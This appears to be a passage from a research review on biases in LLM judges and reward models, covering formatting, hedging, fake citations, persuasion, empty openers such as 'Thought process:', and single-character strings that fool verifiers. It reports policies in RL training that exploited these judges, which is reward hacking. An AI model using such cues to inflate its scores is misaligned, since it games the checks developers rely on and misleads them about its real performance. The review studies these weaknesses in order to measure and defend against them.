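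Soumik measured length separately, by pairing 50 short answers with expanded versions meant to add no new facts. On the same scale from −1 to 1, Llama (0.44), Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.40) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.24) preferred the longer answer. GPT-4o was close to neutral at −0.04, and Claude leaned towards the shorter answer at −0.12, a margin of six pairs. The paper still lists among its main claims that all five judges prefer conciseness, but that result came from an analysis that assumed the expanded answer was always in the same position. In 16 of the 50 pairs, the answer in that position was the shorter one. The corrected scores also contradict the paper's statement that style bias exceeded length bias in every judge, since Llama's style bias was slightly smaller than its length bias. In a further test on 25 answers, all five judges reliably preferred a complete answer to one cut to about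 40% of its length, so none of them simply favoured shorter answers.

### What reduces the preference for Markdown

Soumik compared nine ways of running a judge. One used a plain prompt. Others added a five-criterion rubric, step-by-step reasoning before the verdict, a second showing of each pair in reverse order, a vote among several calls or several models, a reference answer, or a combination of these.

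Step-by-step reasoning reduced the style-bias score most, from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude and from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both judges still strongly preferred Markdown. Showing the answers in both orders changed the score by at most 0.06, as expected, because the formatting moves with the answer.

Combining a rubric, reasoning and both answer orders produced the highest agreement with human verdicts on 400 comparisons from MT-Bench, the benchmark of Zheng and colleagues. Agreement rose from 58.0% to 69.5% for Claude and from 63.5% to 71.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. But the same combination slightly increased Claude's style bias, from 0.68 to 0.73, so higher agreement with people doesn't show that a judge has become less susceptible to formatting.

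The combination can also reduce accuracy. It lowered Llama's from 66.5% to 53.5% on LLMBar, a benchmark in which one answer is clearly better and the other has superficial appeal. When the verdicts from the two answer orders conflict, the combination records a tie, which discards some correct verdicts because LLMBar always has a better answer. Step-by-step reasoning alone raised Claude's accuracy on the benchmark from 74.0% to 87.0%. Soumik recommends converting all answers to the same format before judging, which removes the formatting cue instead of asking the judge to ignore it. Some public leaderboards instead adjust for style statistically.

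Developers who train their own reward model can also reduce formatting bias during training. Zhang and colleagues gave a reward model two outputs, one for quality and one for formatting, and penalised any correlation between the quality output and the amount of bold type or number of list items. The win rate of answers with bold type fell from 89.0% to 50.5% and that of answers with lists from 92.5% to 53.0%, with little loss of accuracy on a standard test of reward models. Deleting the training pairs that contained these patterns also removed the bias, but it discarded 57% of the data, and accuracy dropped.

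### Program code with a cosmetic change

Zhang and colleagues, like Soumik, compared answers of roughly equal quality, so they could not test whether formatting makes a judge accept a wrong answer. Researchers can test this with code, because running a program on test cases has already established whether it works. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025) collected 200 programming-contest problems in each of five languages, with one correct and one incorrect human solution per problem, and removed all comments. They then changed the programs in six ways that did not affect their behaviour and asked six models whether the code was correct, without showing them tests or a reference solution.

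For GPT-4o judging Python, the share of programs it accepted was as follows.

| Change to the program | Correct programs accepted | Wrong programs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7% | 36.9% |
| Comment "correct code" | 92.2% | 49.0% |
| Comment implying an expert author | 84.6% | 39.2% |
| Random 24-letter variable names | 87.3% | 44.6% |
| One function that is never used | 77.7% | 32.8% |
| Comment implying a beginner author | 79.6% | 29.0% |
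| Comments that misdescribe the task | 60.5% | 17.5% |

The "correct code" comment, which is a claim of verification rather than a formatting change, raised the false-positive rate by 12 points. Llama 3.1-70B was more susceptible, accepting 42% of wrong Python programs with the comment and 17% without it. Misleading descriptions had the largest negative effect, but they are not quite surface cues because they add a false claim about what the program does.

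Most of these changes made GPT-4o either more or less willing to accept programs in general, but had little effect on its ability to tell correct programs from incorrect ones. The gap between the acceptance rates for correct and incorrect programs is 48 points for the original programs and stays between 43 and 51 points under every change. A policy in training could therefore use the changes that increase acceptance to raise its score on wrong answers as well as correct ones.

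Renaming variables and adding unused functions come closest of the six to changing only a program's appearance. Moon and colleagues examined both more closely with Gemini 2.0 Flash on Python. Random one-letter names made the judge stricter, but names of two letters or more made it more lenient, and the effect grew with name length. Adding one unused function did not shift verdicts in a consistent direction across judges. Adding eight made the programs more than five times as long and raised the acceptance of wrong programs from 36.5% to 53.4%. Moon and colleagues acknowledge that length may account for much of this increase.

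They also had Gemini write test cases first and assess the program against them. Misleading descriptions then lowered the acceptance of correct programs by only 3.3 points, down from 10.8. The "correct code" comment still raised acceptance by 8.1 points for correct programs and 6.7 for wrong ones, compared with 8.4 and 11.7 under the ordinary prompt. The new procedure also lowered Gemini's accuracy on unaltered programs from 72% to 67%.

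### Blank lines and extra spaces

Stray spaces are a purer test of sensitivity to layout than Markdown, because Markdown can help a reader and stray spaces usually cannot. In *Judge Reliability Harness*, Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) changed the blank lines between paragraphs, the spaces within lines or the indentation, and left the words alone. Four judges (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick) then graded the altered texts, which included school essays marked from 1 to 6, answers to requests for dangerous information, and answers to other harmful requests.

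On the essays, the judges gave the expected score in 35% to 53% of cases after a layout change, depending on the change, and in 60% after a paraphrase. Dev and colleagues conclude that judges are more sensitive to formatting than to rewording. But when the judges graded unaltered essays repeatedly, they gave the expected score only 37.5% of the time. Much of the apparent effect of layout on these essays may therefore come from the judges' ordinary inconsistency.

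The size of the errors supports the same conclusion, with one exception. Averaged over the four judges, scores for repeated essays were 0.8 points from the expected score. The average error was smaller for two of the layout changes (0.5 and 0.7 points) but larger for the third (1.3 points), so that kind of spacing may have had a real effect. On the two sets of answers to harmful requests, accuracy was 1 to 18 points lower after layout changes than on repeated text. Each test used about ten texts, so some of these gaps could easily be due to chance. The figures also count errors in both directions, so they do not show that any layout raises scores.

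Dev and colleagues also edited the transcripts of AI agents, but those edits introduced or repaired violations of the grading criteria, so they test whether judges notice a change of substance. The researchers did not measure how layout alone affects the grading of agent transcripts.

### From an edited answer to a trained policy

The edited answers give good evidence that many judges prefer bold type and lists when two answers differ in little else. They give much weaker evidence about how many points the formatting adds, because the clearest results come from pairwise choices. A developer who trains on a 1–10 rating or a rubric cannot work out from a 90% win rate how much formatting raises the reward. The preference can also disappear or reverse depending on the judge, the topic and the kind of formatting.

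The edits also don't show how quickly a policy would exploit the preference. That depends partly on how often the policy already uses the format. Zhang and colleagues found bold type in 54% of the answers that Llama-3-8B-it gave to AlpacaEval prompts, and lists in 68%. When formats are already this common, training can reinforce them from the first step, without a slow early phase. The rise in scores from formatting is also likely to look like an upward drift, because many answers already get the bonus at the start and the others can gain only a small amount by adopting the format.

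Zhang and colleagues studied the effect in training by deliberately training reward models to prefer certain formatting. They first removed every example with the relevant format from the preference data, then added pairs in which the formatted answer won. Adding 0.7% of such pairs for bold text raised the win rate of bold answers from 57.5% to 88.0%, and adding 0.7% for lists raised the win rate of answers with lists from 51.0% to 77.5%.

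They then trained policies on the verdicts of a reward model biased towards both formats. In one set of runs, the policy answered all 60,000 prompts before training. In another, it trained in three rounds of 20,000 prompts and wrote new answers at the start of each round. After one round, the second policy used bold and lists about as much as the first did after all 60,000 prompts, and it used them even more in later rounds. The reward model stayed the same, but each new round began with a policy that already used more formatting, so the reward model had more heavily formatted answers to choose from. A test on a fixed set of edited answers does not measure this feedback.

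## Experiments that change only how confident the wording is

An editor can make an answer sound more confident by removing a hedge ("x is probably 6.5" becomes "x is 6.5"), adding an assertive phrase ("x is definitely 6.5"), or adding an appeal to authority ("x is 6.5, according to a standard textbook"). Each change needs its own test because one may raise a judge's score while another lowers it.

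Experiments often change confident wording together with other cues. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026), a language model adds invented citations and academic jargon to wrong answers and rewrites correct answers in a casual, hedged style. A judge's preference for the wrong answer could then be due to the citations, the jargon or the hedges. Even comparing "definitely" with "probably" can't show whether the first word raises the score or the second lowers it, unless the experiment also includes a version with neither word.

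### Hedges and assertive phrases against plain wording

In *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) introduced EMBER, a benchmark that includes the simplest form of this experiment. They took the 20 expressions of certainty and the 20 of uncertainty that language models use most, had GPT-4o work them into existing answers, and had people check that the results read naturally.

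One part of EMBER tests pointwise judging on 2,000 answers to factual questions. GPT-4 and Microsoft's New Bing wrote the answers, and people had marked each one as correct or incorrect. The judge sees a reference answer and decides whether the model's answer is correct. The table shows the percentage of GPT-4's answers that each judge accepted.

| | Correct, assertive | Correct, plain | Correct, hedged | Wrong, assertive | Wrong, plain | Wrong, hedged |
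|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 90.1 | 95.0 | 47.8 | 38.4 | 53.2 | 12.8 |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.4 | 94.8 | 91.8 | 26.3 | 32.1 | 23.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 77.9 | 82.6 | 77.4 | 8.9 | 14.7 | 10.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5 | 86.5 | 88.5 | 8.6 | 8.3 | 11.5 |
| GPT-4o | 91.2 | 92.7 | 73.7 | 16.7 | 17.9 | 11.4 |

Hedges made four of the five judges stricter with both correct and wrong answers, while the fifth, GPT-4 Turbo, became slightly more lenient. The effect on GPT-4o was large, at 19 points for correct answers, but only 6.6 points for those from New Bing.

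No judge accepted more of GPT-4's correct answers when they contained an assertive phrase, and four judges accepted fewer of the wrong ones. (GPT-4 Turbo's increase of 0.3 points in wrong answers accepted is less than one answer out of 156.) The judges seem to mark down comments about certainty in general, and expressions of doubt more than expressions of confidence. A policy trained against such a judge would raise its score by dropping "probably" but would usually lower it by adding "definitely".

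Some of the hedges are strong. One says the model cannot provide a definitive answer and then gives an answer, which a judge might reasonably read as declining to answer. But people graded such answers without difficulty. Lee and colleagues had nine people grade 100 answers, with three people assigned to each version. The graders, who also saw the reference, agreed with the original marks 87.3% of the time for the plain and assertive versions and 87.0% for the hedged one.

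The other part of EMBER tests pairwise judging, with 823 instructions that each have one correct and one wrong answer. Each answer can be plain, assertive or hedged, which gives nine combinations, and every judge compared each pair in both orders. When both answers were plain, GPT-4o chose the correct one 93.3% of the time and Llama-3-8B 77.0%. Adding an assertive phrase to the wrong answer made it less likely to win, raising these figures to 95.1% and 84.1%. Accuracy also rose for the other three judges, by 1.0 to 4.4 points.

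Hedging the correct answer lowered the judges' accuracy much more. When the wrong answer was plain, GPT-4o chose the hedged correct answer 88.3% of the time and Llama-3-8B 46.8%, slightly worse than guessing. Even here, adding an assertive phrase to the wrong answer raised accuracy, to 90.3% for GPT-4o and 52.2% for Llama-3-8B.

In a last experiment, Lee and colleagues had Llama-3-70B compare answers from GPT-4o and the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, without requiring that exactly one be correct. The judge preferred GPT-4o's answers 58.6% of the time, but only 22.8% of the time after the researchers added hedges to them. In earlier tests, hedging GPT-4's correct answers had lowered the same judge's acceptance rate by only 3 points, and its accuracy had fallen by 16.5 points when a hedged correct answer was paired with an unhedged wrong one. The questions differed between these tests, but the pattern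 suggests that hedges matter more when the judge has less other information to use.

Assertive phrasing may work differently in longer texts. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, report that cues of confidence and extra length shifted judges' choices even between otherwise identical summaries. They also tested a procedure in which the judge first records its evidence on each criterion, with quotations, and then must score from those notes without changing them. This made its verdicts more stable when the summaries carried misleading labels.

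### A preference that appears only in comparisons

*Confidence as a Tie-Breaker* (Datta and Baitalik, 2026) began with a pilot that seemed to confirm that judges penalize hedging. The pilot used 80 answers to five factual questions, in English, Hindi, Bengali and Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. GPT-4o-mini, judging with a reference answer, accepted 19 of the 20 correct plain answers (95%) but only 12 of the 20 correct hedged ones (60%).

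The researchers read through the pilot's errors and found that some hedged sentences, especially in Hindi, were unnatural or ambiguous. They rewrote the templates and expanded the benchmark to 320 questions and 5,120 answers. Pointwise accuracy rose to 99.8%, and the judge accepted 99.84% of correct plain answers and 99.92% of correct hedged ones. Seven of the ten remaining errors came from a single question, where the benchmark counted "Luna" as a wrong name for the Moon. Most of the pilot's penalty on hedged answers had therefore come from badly written hedges.

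The pairwise results were very different. Datta and Baitalik asked the judge to choose the more correct of two answers or declare a tie, in 1,280 comparisons of each kind.

| | Unhedged answer wins | Hedged answer wins | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both correct | 1,276 | 0 | 4 |
| Both wrong | 116 | 30 | 1,134 |
| Hedged correct, unhedged wrong | 2 | 1,277 | 1 |

Datta and Baitalik call the unhedged answers assertive, but their templates state the answer without adding phrases such as "definitely". The experiment therefore tests the effect of removing hedges, and its result is compatible with EMBER, where plain answers did better than both hedged and assertive ones.

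The pointwise and pairwise results are also compatible. Suppose the judge internally scores a correct answer 9 and a wrong one 1, subtracts 0.1 for a hedge, and accepts anything above 5. In pointwise judging, the hedge never changes a verdict, because correct answers score 9 or 8.9 and wrong ones score 1 or 0.9. In pairwise judging, an unhedged correct answer always beats a hedged correct one, but a hedged correct answer still beats an unhedged wrong one. In general, a hedge changes a pointwise verdict only when the answer's score is close to the threshold, and a pairwise verdict only when the two answers' scores are close to each other. EMBER's answers were longer and less clear-cut, so more of them may have been close to the threshold, which would help explain why GPT-4o penalised hedges there in pointwise judging.

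This simple model does not explain why the judge rated most comparisons of two wrong answers as ties. It may have stopped comparing the answers with each other once neither matched the reference.

The two formats would have different effects in training. Suppose a policy writes four correct answers to a question, two plain and two hedged. If the reward is GPT-4o-mini's pointwise verdict, all four answers get the same reward, so every advantage under GRPO is zero and the hedges stay. If the reward is instead the fraction of the other three answers that each one beats, with a tie counting as half a win, each plain answer gets 0.83 and each hedged answer gets 0.17. Their advantages are then +1 and −1, so training removes the hedges.

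The judge still chooses a correct answer over a wrong one whatever the wording, so this doesn't train the policy to prefer wrong answers. But readers can no longer tell which answers the policy had low confidence in. The scores wouldn't reveal this change either. When a policy's answers compete only with one another, each win for one answer is a loss for another, so the average reward is always 0.5 and shows neither an upward drift nor a high-score mode. To detect the change, a developer would have to count the hedges or compare new answers with a fixed set of old ones.

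The 2 reversals in 1,280 comparisons are reassuring only for judges that see a reference. If a judge without a reference finds a hedged correct answer and an unhedged wrong one about equally plausible, the preference for unhedged wording could lead it to choose the wrong one. Datta and Baitalik did not test this, and they used only one judge and very short answers. They also note that short factual questions may call for plain statements, in which case a judge has some reason to prefer them.

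### Persuasive language in wrong solutions

Ratings can reveal a small preference that accept-or-reject verdicts hide. In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write solutions to problems from six benchmarks, with mathematical errors in them. They then added persuasive language without correcting the errors, and 14 judges rated the solutions from 0 to 5. The seven persuasion techniques included flattery, appeals to pity, claims of popular support and appeals to expert opinion, so the experiment covers much more than confident wording.

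All 14 judges gave higher ratings in at least some conditions. Hwang and colleagues describe GPT-4o as the most robust judge, but this is questionable because they also report that persuasion succeeded less often on the smaller GPT-4o mini. GPT-4o's largest increase was 4.2%, from 3.16 to 3.30 points. The average increases they give for each technique count only the cases in which the rating rose. GPT-4o's rating rose in 14 of its 42 results (seven techniques on each of six benchmarks) and fell by about 0.7% on average across all 42.

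That average understates the risk in training, because training would reinforce only the techniques that raised the score. The two techniques that worked best on GPT-4o, an appeal to the judge's earlier verdicts and a reminder of the effort behind the solution, raised its ratings in 9 of 12 cases. Combining techniques also had a larger effect than using one alone. On Qwen 2.5 14B, the best pair raised ratings by up to 10.6%, compared with 3.4% for the best single technique.

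Even so, the persuasion mattered less than the judges' leniency. When these flawed solutions contained no persuasive language, GPT-3.5 Turbo still gave them average ratings of 3.9 to 4.4 out of 5, depending on the benchmark.

Telling Qwen 2.5 14B to ignore persuasion weakened the effect of some techniques but not others. Asking it to reason step by step tended to make it more susceptible, because it repeated the persuasive language in its justification. In Soumik's experiments, step-by-step reasoning reduced the preference for Markdown, so a remedy for one kind of cue may not work for another.

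### Appeals to authority

Hwang and colleagues found that appeals to expert opinion raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's ratings on all six benchmarks, by 3.3% to 6.2%, but lowered GPT-4o's on five of them. Tests with invented citations show a similar difference between older and newer judges.

In an early study, *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?*, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that fake references swayed both people and language models. Ye and colleagues then included authority bias among the 12 biases in their benchmark, CALM. They took 150 pairs of answers, added an invented book, web address or quotation to the worse answer, and measured how often six judges kept their original verdict. ChatGPT kept its verdict in 66% of cases, and the other five judges kept theirs in 78% to 87%. Web addresses had the least influence.

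These figures also reflect the judges' ordinary inconsistency. On the larger set of pairs from which the 150 came, ChatGPT repeated 91% of its verdicts when given the same pair again, and GPT-4 Turbo repeated 86%. The citations therefore had a clear effect on ChatGPT but hardly any on GPT-4 Turbo, which kept 85% of its verdicts when they were added. CALM's measure also counts a switch away from a cited answer the same as a switch towards one.

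Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, repeated the test with newly generated citations and measured whether these made judges choose an answer more or less often. They also added citations to the better answer, because a bias against citations doesn't cause wrong choices when only the worse answer has one. The table shows the percentage-point change in how often each judge chose an answer after a citation was added to it.

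| | Citation on the worse answer | Citation on the better answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | +12 | +6 |
| GPT-4o | −13 | −14 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −36 | −32 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −19 | −36 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −14 | −39 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | −22 | −38 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | −22 | −36 |

Only the oldest judge rewarded the citations. The May 2024 version of GPT-4o, which Lukassen and colleagues took from CALM's list of judges, already avoided answers with citations, and all five judges from 2026 avoided them strongly. The newer judges aren't necessarily more accurate, because they also avoided better answers that contained a citation. But the citations were fake and some were implausible, so avoiding them may have been reasonable. Lukassen and colleagues did not test real citations. A policy trained against these newer judges would probably learn to leave out invented sources, and might leave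 out genuine ones too.

The 2026 judges also chose a better answer 55 to 77 percentage points less often when it was rewritten in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone. Emotional tone and confidence are easily mixed, as in one angry rewrite that berates the reader while insisting that the result is obvious. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the rewrites and may have made the answers less clear as well as more emotional, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

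Authority can still influence a judge when it comes from outside the answer. *The Silent Judge* (2025) labelled answers by their supposed author and found that judges favoured experts over other people, people over language models, and language models over unknown authors. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) describes two judges that inspected a database after an AI agent had moved its contents. Both confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived. One had also received a false, unfavourable assessment attributed to an expert, and it scored the run 0.70 and failed it, while the other gave it 0.99. A policy cannot normally write such notes itself, so the danger lies more in how a grading system is designed than in what a policy learns to put in its answers.

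Reward models return a score instead of a verdict. Leng and colleagues (2024) reported in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* that these models favour answers that state high confidence, regardless of the answers' quality. Lukassen and colleagues did not test reward models, but they tested eight typed decision models, which similarly return a probability for each option and write no text. All eight lowered the probability of an answer when it gained an invented citation. This does not contradict Leng and colleagues, since a citation is not a statement of confidence. On roughly a fifth of the prompts with a citation on the worse answer, the typical model's probability moved by more than 0.10 while its choice stayed the same, so the shift would not be visible from the verdict alone. If a developer used that probability as the reward, the policy's reward would change by the full amount of the shift.

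## Experiments with empty openers and claims of having checked

An answer can mention reasoning or checking that it does not contain. Phrases such as "Let's solve this problem step by step" and "I have double-checked this" give a reader no reason to believe the answer is correct. Researchers have mostly tested such phrases as the whole of an answer, and there is much less evidence about how they affect a judge's score when added to a full solution.

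### Openers with nothing after them

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) discovered the effect of empty openers by accident, as they report in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*. They were training a policy on questions with reference answers, using Qwen2.5-72B as the judge, when the policy's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. The policy had stopped solving the questions and wrote only phrases such as "Solution", "Thought process:" or "Let's solve this problem step by step.", which the judge kept accepting as correct. The drop in length revealed that the policy was repeating a few templates, which the accept-or-reject scores alone would not have shown.

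Zhao and colleagues then submitted ten strings as complete answers to questions from five benchmarks. Six were openers in various languages, and the others were a blank space, a full stop, a comma and a colon. The standard prompt contained instructions to compare the final answer with the reference and to reject anything unclear or incomplete. None of the strings contains an answer, so every acceptance is a false positive. The table gives the false-positive rates, in percent, for the blank space and for "Let's solve this problem step by step."

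| | General questions, blank | General questions, opener | School maths, blank | School maths, opener | Competition maths, blank | Competition maths, opener |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 49.7 | 70.5 | 89.0 | 90.8 | 17.9 | 76.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.8 | 15.4 | 14.4 | 15.2 | 3.1 | 8.6 |
| Llama 3-70B | 76.8 | 59.8 | 88.5 | 86.6 | 95.1 | 61.0 |
| GPT-4o | 9.4 | 23.8 | 35.9 | 53.6 | 3.9 | 15.3 |
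| o1 | 0.3 | 2.2 | 17.2 | 37.3 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.0 | 4.1 | 14.8 | 6.4 | 56.2 | 47.7 |

The blank space is a useful control because it contains no announcement. GPT-4o accepted the opener 11 to 18 points more often than the blank on all five benchmarks, so the announcement itself seems to raise its acceptance rate somewhat. Llama 3-70B accepted the opener less often than the blank on all five, and Claude Sonnet 4 did so on the three maths benchmarks. These two models' false positives come mainly from failing to detect that there is no answer.

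One possible reason is that the judge solves the problem itself. The survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) attributes one such vulnerability to judges that answer the question independently instead of evaluating the response, and adds that larger models do this more. A judge that works out x = 8 and sees that this matches the reference might say yes without using the submitted answer. An experiment by Zhao and colleagues fits this account. When they removed the question from the prompt, Qwen2.5-72B's average false-positive rate over the ten strings fell from 87.6% to zero on school maths and from 54.0% to zero on competition maths. On NaturalReasoning, a set of open-domain questions, it fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%.

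The effect of model size is irregular. In the Qwen2.5 family, the 0.5B model had the lowest false-positive rate, but its verdicts agreed with GPT-4o's barely more than expected by chance. The rate rose sharply at 1.5B and 3B, was low at 7B and 14B, and rose again at 32B and 72B. Averaged over all strings and benchmarks, the rate was 12.6% for the 7B model and 66.8% for the 72B model. Zhao and colleagues recommend mid-sized judges on this basis, but the evidence comes from one family. Llama 3 had high rates at both sizes they tested, 76.9% at 8B and 80.6% at 70B.

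Step-by-step reasoning combined with a majority vote over five verdicts was also an unreliable defence. It cut Qwen2.5-72B's rate on general questions from 51.4% to 5.3%, but raised Qwen2.5-7B's rate on school maths from 12.8% to 87.6%.

Retraining the judge worked much better. Zhao and colleagues added 20,000 examples of wrong answers to 160,000 graded answers from earlier work. Each added example was only the first sentence of a solution by GPT-4o-mini. These sentences typically restate the task, and none matched any of the ten test strings. After fine-tuning on the combined data, Qwen2.5-7B accepted the test strings in 0.1% of cases on average, and in at most 2.9% for any pairing of string and benchmark. It agreed with human graders as often as GPT-4o did.

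However, most of this improvement came from the original 160,000 examples. A Qwen2.5-7B judge fine-tuned on those alone had an average rate of 1.1%. The added examples mainly lowered the rates that were still high, such as 11.5% for the blank space on NaturalReasoning. Zhao and colleagues left for future work the phrases that signal self-verification, which tend to come at the end of an answer.

### Bare claims that the answer is correct

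Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested 13 types of pattern on 471 maths problems. These included such claims, single symbols, gibberish and fake instructions to the grader. For each problem and type, they picked one string at random and submitted it as the answer. The judges also saw the reference answer.

Two of the types resemble claimed verification. Lyu and colleagues, who reused the patterns, list the most frequent string of each. For answer explanations, it is "Correct. This can be proven by applying the following theorems", with no theorems after it. For adversarial prefixes, it is "After analyzing this problem with my advanced algorithms, the answer is correct." The table shows the percentage of each type that some of the judges accepted.

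| | Symbols only | Answer explanations | Adversarial prefixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.3 | 7.6 | 1.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 2.1 | 16.6 | 2.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.4 | 0.0 | 1.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 29.7 | 61.6 | 30.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 18.9 | 37.8 | 4.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 23.6 | 25.5 | 21.7 |
| R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B | 29.5 | 27.6 | 35.0 |
| xVerify-3B-Ia | 0.2 | 1.1 | 0.2 |

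Of the 16 judges in the main results, 11 accepted answer explanations more often than bare symbols, but only 5 did so for adversarial prefixes. So with most judges, claiming to have analysed the problem worked no better than a bare symbol. The comparison is rough because each type includes several strings, and Lyu and colleagues found that a single string's acceptance rate can differ from its type's average by up to 67 points.

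Qwen2.5-72B accepted almost nothing in Huang and colleagues' tests, but it was one of the most easily fooled judges in Zhao and colleagues' tests. The prompts probably explain much of the difference. Huang and colleagues left the question out of their prompt for judges without special training and told those judges to reject nonsensical answers. A false-positive rate therefore depends on both the model and its prompt.

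Some newer judges reject bare claims. Lyu and colleagues tested 14 fixed strings on two models from 2026. Qwen3.8-27B accepted "Thought process:" on 1.5% of problems, "True" on 0.4%, and none of the other twelve strings. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B accepted an opening curly bracket on 84.7% of problems, "Thought process:" on 3.2%, and essentially nothing else. A judge can therefore reject claims of correctness and still have a serious flaw that a policy could exploit.

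### A more accurate judge that failed in training

Huang and colleagues also used two of these judges in GRPO training. A rule-based program first compared each answer with the reference, and a judge then reconsidered the answers that the program had rejected. One judge was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. The other, R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B, was the same model after fine-tuning on about 20,000 examples of grading. Among answers the program had rejected, fine-tuning raised the share of correct answers that the judge recognised from 49% to 62%, and the share of accepted answers that were correct from 68% to 73%.

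The policy exploited the fine-tuned judge anyway. After about 450 training iterations, the reward rose sharply while GPT-4o's assessment of the same policy fell steeply. Most of the answers that exploited the judge were a single character, such as an opening curly bracket, or long gibberish. With the less accurate judge, the reward and GPT-4o's assessment stayed close together. In that run, the policy's average accuracy on maths benchmarks peaked at 57.3%, against 55.6% with the fine-tuned judge and 55.0% with the rule-based program alone.

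Lyu and colleagues tested the curly bracket by itself and found that the fine-tuned judge accepted it on 63% of problems and the original on 13%. The two judges' averages for symbols are much closer, at 29.5% and 23.6%. Huang and colleagues suggest that their policy was too weak to find the original judge's flaws. Lyu and colleagues later gave policies a head start by planting the patterns in their training data. Those policies exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in one of three. This is consistent with Lyu and colleagues' finding that the first exploit depends on how often the policy writes a string as well as on how often the judge accepts it.

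Fine-tuning does not always make a judge exploitable. Huang and colleagues also trained with xVerify-3B-Ia, a fine-tuned judge that gives its verdict without writing out any reasoning, and its reward never differed from GPT-4o's by more than 0.004. They think a misleading answer has more opportunity to influence the verdict when the judge writes out its reasoning.

### Reasoning attached to a full answer

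A chain of reasoning is more than a surface cue because a judge can examine its steps, but it can still mislead a judge that gives credit for its presence without examining them. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) had Qwen3-8B answer 500 factual questions, and it got 23.2% right. Judges without reference answers then assessed each answer, once alone and once with the reasoning that led to it. The table shows the percentages of wrong and correct answers that each judge accepted, calculated from the paper's results.

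| | Wrong, answer only | Wrong, with reasoning | Correct, answer only | Correct, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50 | 86 | 84 | 96 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 77 | 92 | 90 | 97 |
| GLM-4-Z1-32B | 19 | 57 | 75 | 85 |
| GPT-4o | 30 | 29 | 89 | 83 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45 | 23 | 91 | 75 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 | 8 | 91 | 56 |

The reasoning made the weaker judges more lenient with both correct and wrong answers. Because most of the answers were wrong, these judges became less accurate. DeepSeek-V3.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 became stricter, and GPT-4o changed little. Claude's overall accuracy rose from 75.8% to 84.0%, but it now rejected 44% of the correct answers. If half of the answers had been correct, the same acceptance rates would have made Claude less accurate with the reasoning than without it. Only DeepSeek became better at telling correct answers from wrong ones, as measured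 by the gap between its acceptance rates for the two.

A benchmark of mostly correct answers can hide this leniency. On GSM8K, a school maths benchmark, Qwen3-8B got 94% of the answers right. When the same model judged all these answers with the reasoning shown, it accepted 99% of them, and its accuracy as a judge rose from 75.2% to 94.6%. However, it accepted 26 of the 30 wrong answers, up from 12 without the reasoning.

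Tu and colleagues then tested whether the reasoning has to be coherent. They inserted four true but irrelevant statements, such as how long the Earth takes to orbit the Sun, into the reasoning chains for another set of factual questions. When placed at the start, these statements reduced the share of answers that Qwen3-8B accepted from 91% to 61%, about the same as with no reasoning (63%). GPT-4o's share fell from 48.6% to 18.4%. For these two judges, the presence of reasoning was not enough. Llama 3.1-8B still accepted 92.8%, down from 97.2%. The statements usually had less effect when placed at the end.

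When all four opening statements were false, Qwen3-8B's acceptance fell further, to 47.6%, but GPT-4o's rose to 23.4%. This weakens the evidence that judges respond to the truth of the statements. The figures also combine correct and wrong answers, and a judge might reasonably distrust reasoning that begins with irrelevant facts.

Tu and colleagues report that reasoning chains written by DeepSeek-V3.1 made every judge, including the strong ones, more likely to accept wrong answers. They attribute this to how plausible and well structured the chains look. None of the judges wrote out its own reasoning before giving a verdict, and doing so might have changed the results.

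### Adding only a claim of having checked

The cleanest test of claimed verification would add a sentence such as "I have double-checked this" to otherwise identical answers. A brief search found no published experiment that does this, although one may exist.

The closest result is probably from Moon and colleagues, who found that a "correct code" comment made GPT-4o accept more wrong programs, but the comment does not mention a check. Some of the reasoning chains in Tu and colleagues' study do mention checking. In one that misled weak judges, Qwen3-8B names the wrong person as the girl in a music video, writes "Let me make sure", and then repeats the name without checking anything. The experiment does not separate the effect of such a phrase from the effect of the surrounding reasoning.

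Judges can also ignore evidence of a real check. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), models argued for competing answers using quotations that the system marked as verified or unverified. The paper reports that, with the first prompts, the judge gave as much weight to unverified quotations as to verified ones. It gave the unverified ones less weight only after the researchers explained the marks more explicitly.

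The effect of a claim of checking can't be inferred from the experiments with near-empty answers, because those gave the judges a reference, and such a claim is likely to matter most without one. The defences also differ. A program that requires a final answer would reject "Thought process:" but accept "x = 6.5. I have double-checked this." An opener on its own also replaces the solution, so the fall in answer length reveals the exploit, whereas a claim of checking only adds a sentence to an otherwise unchanged answer.

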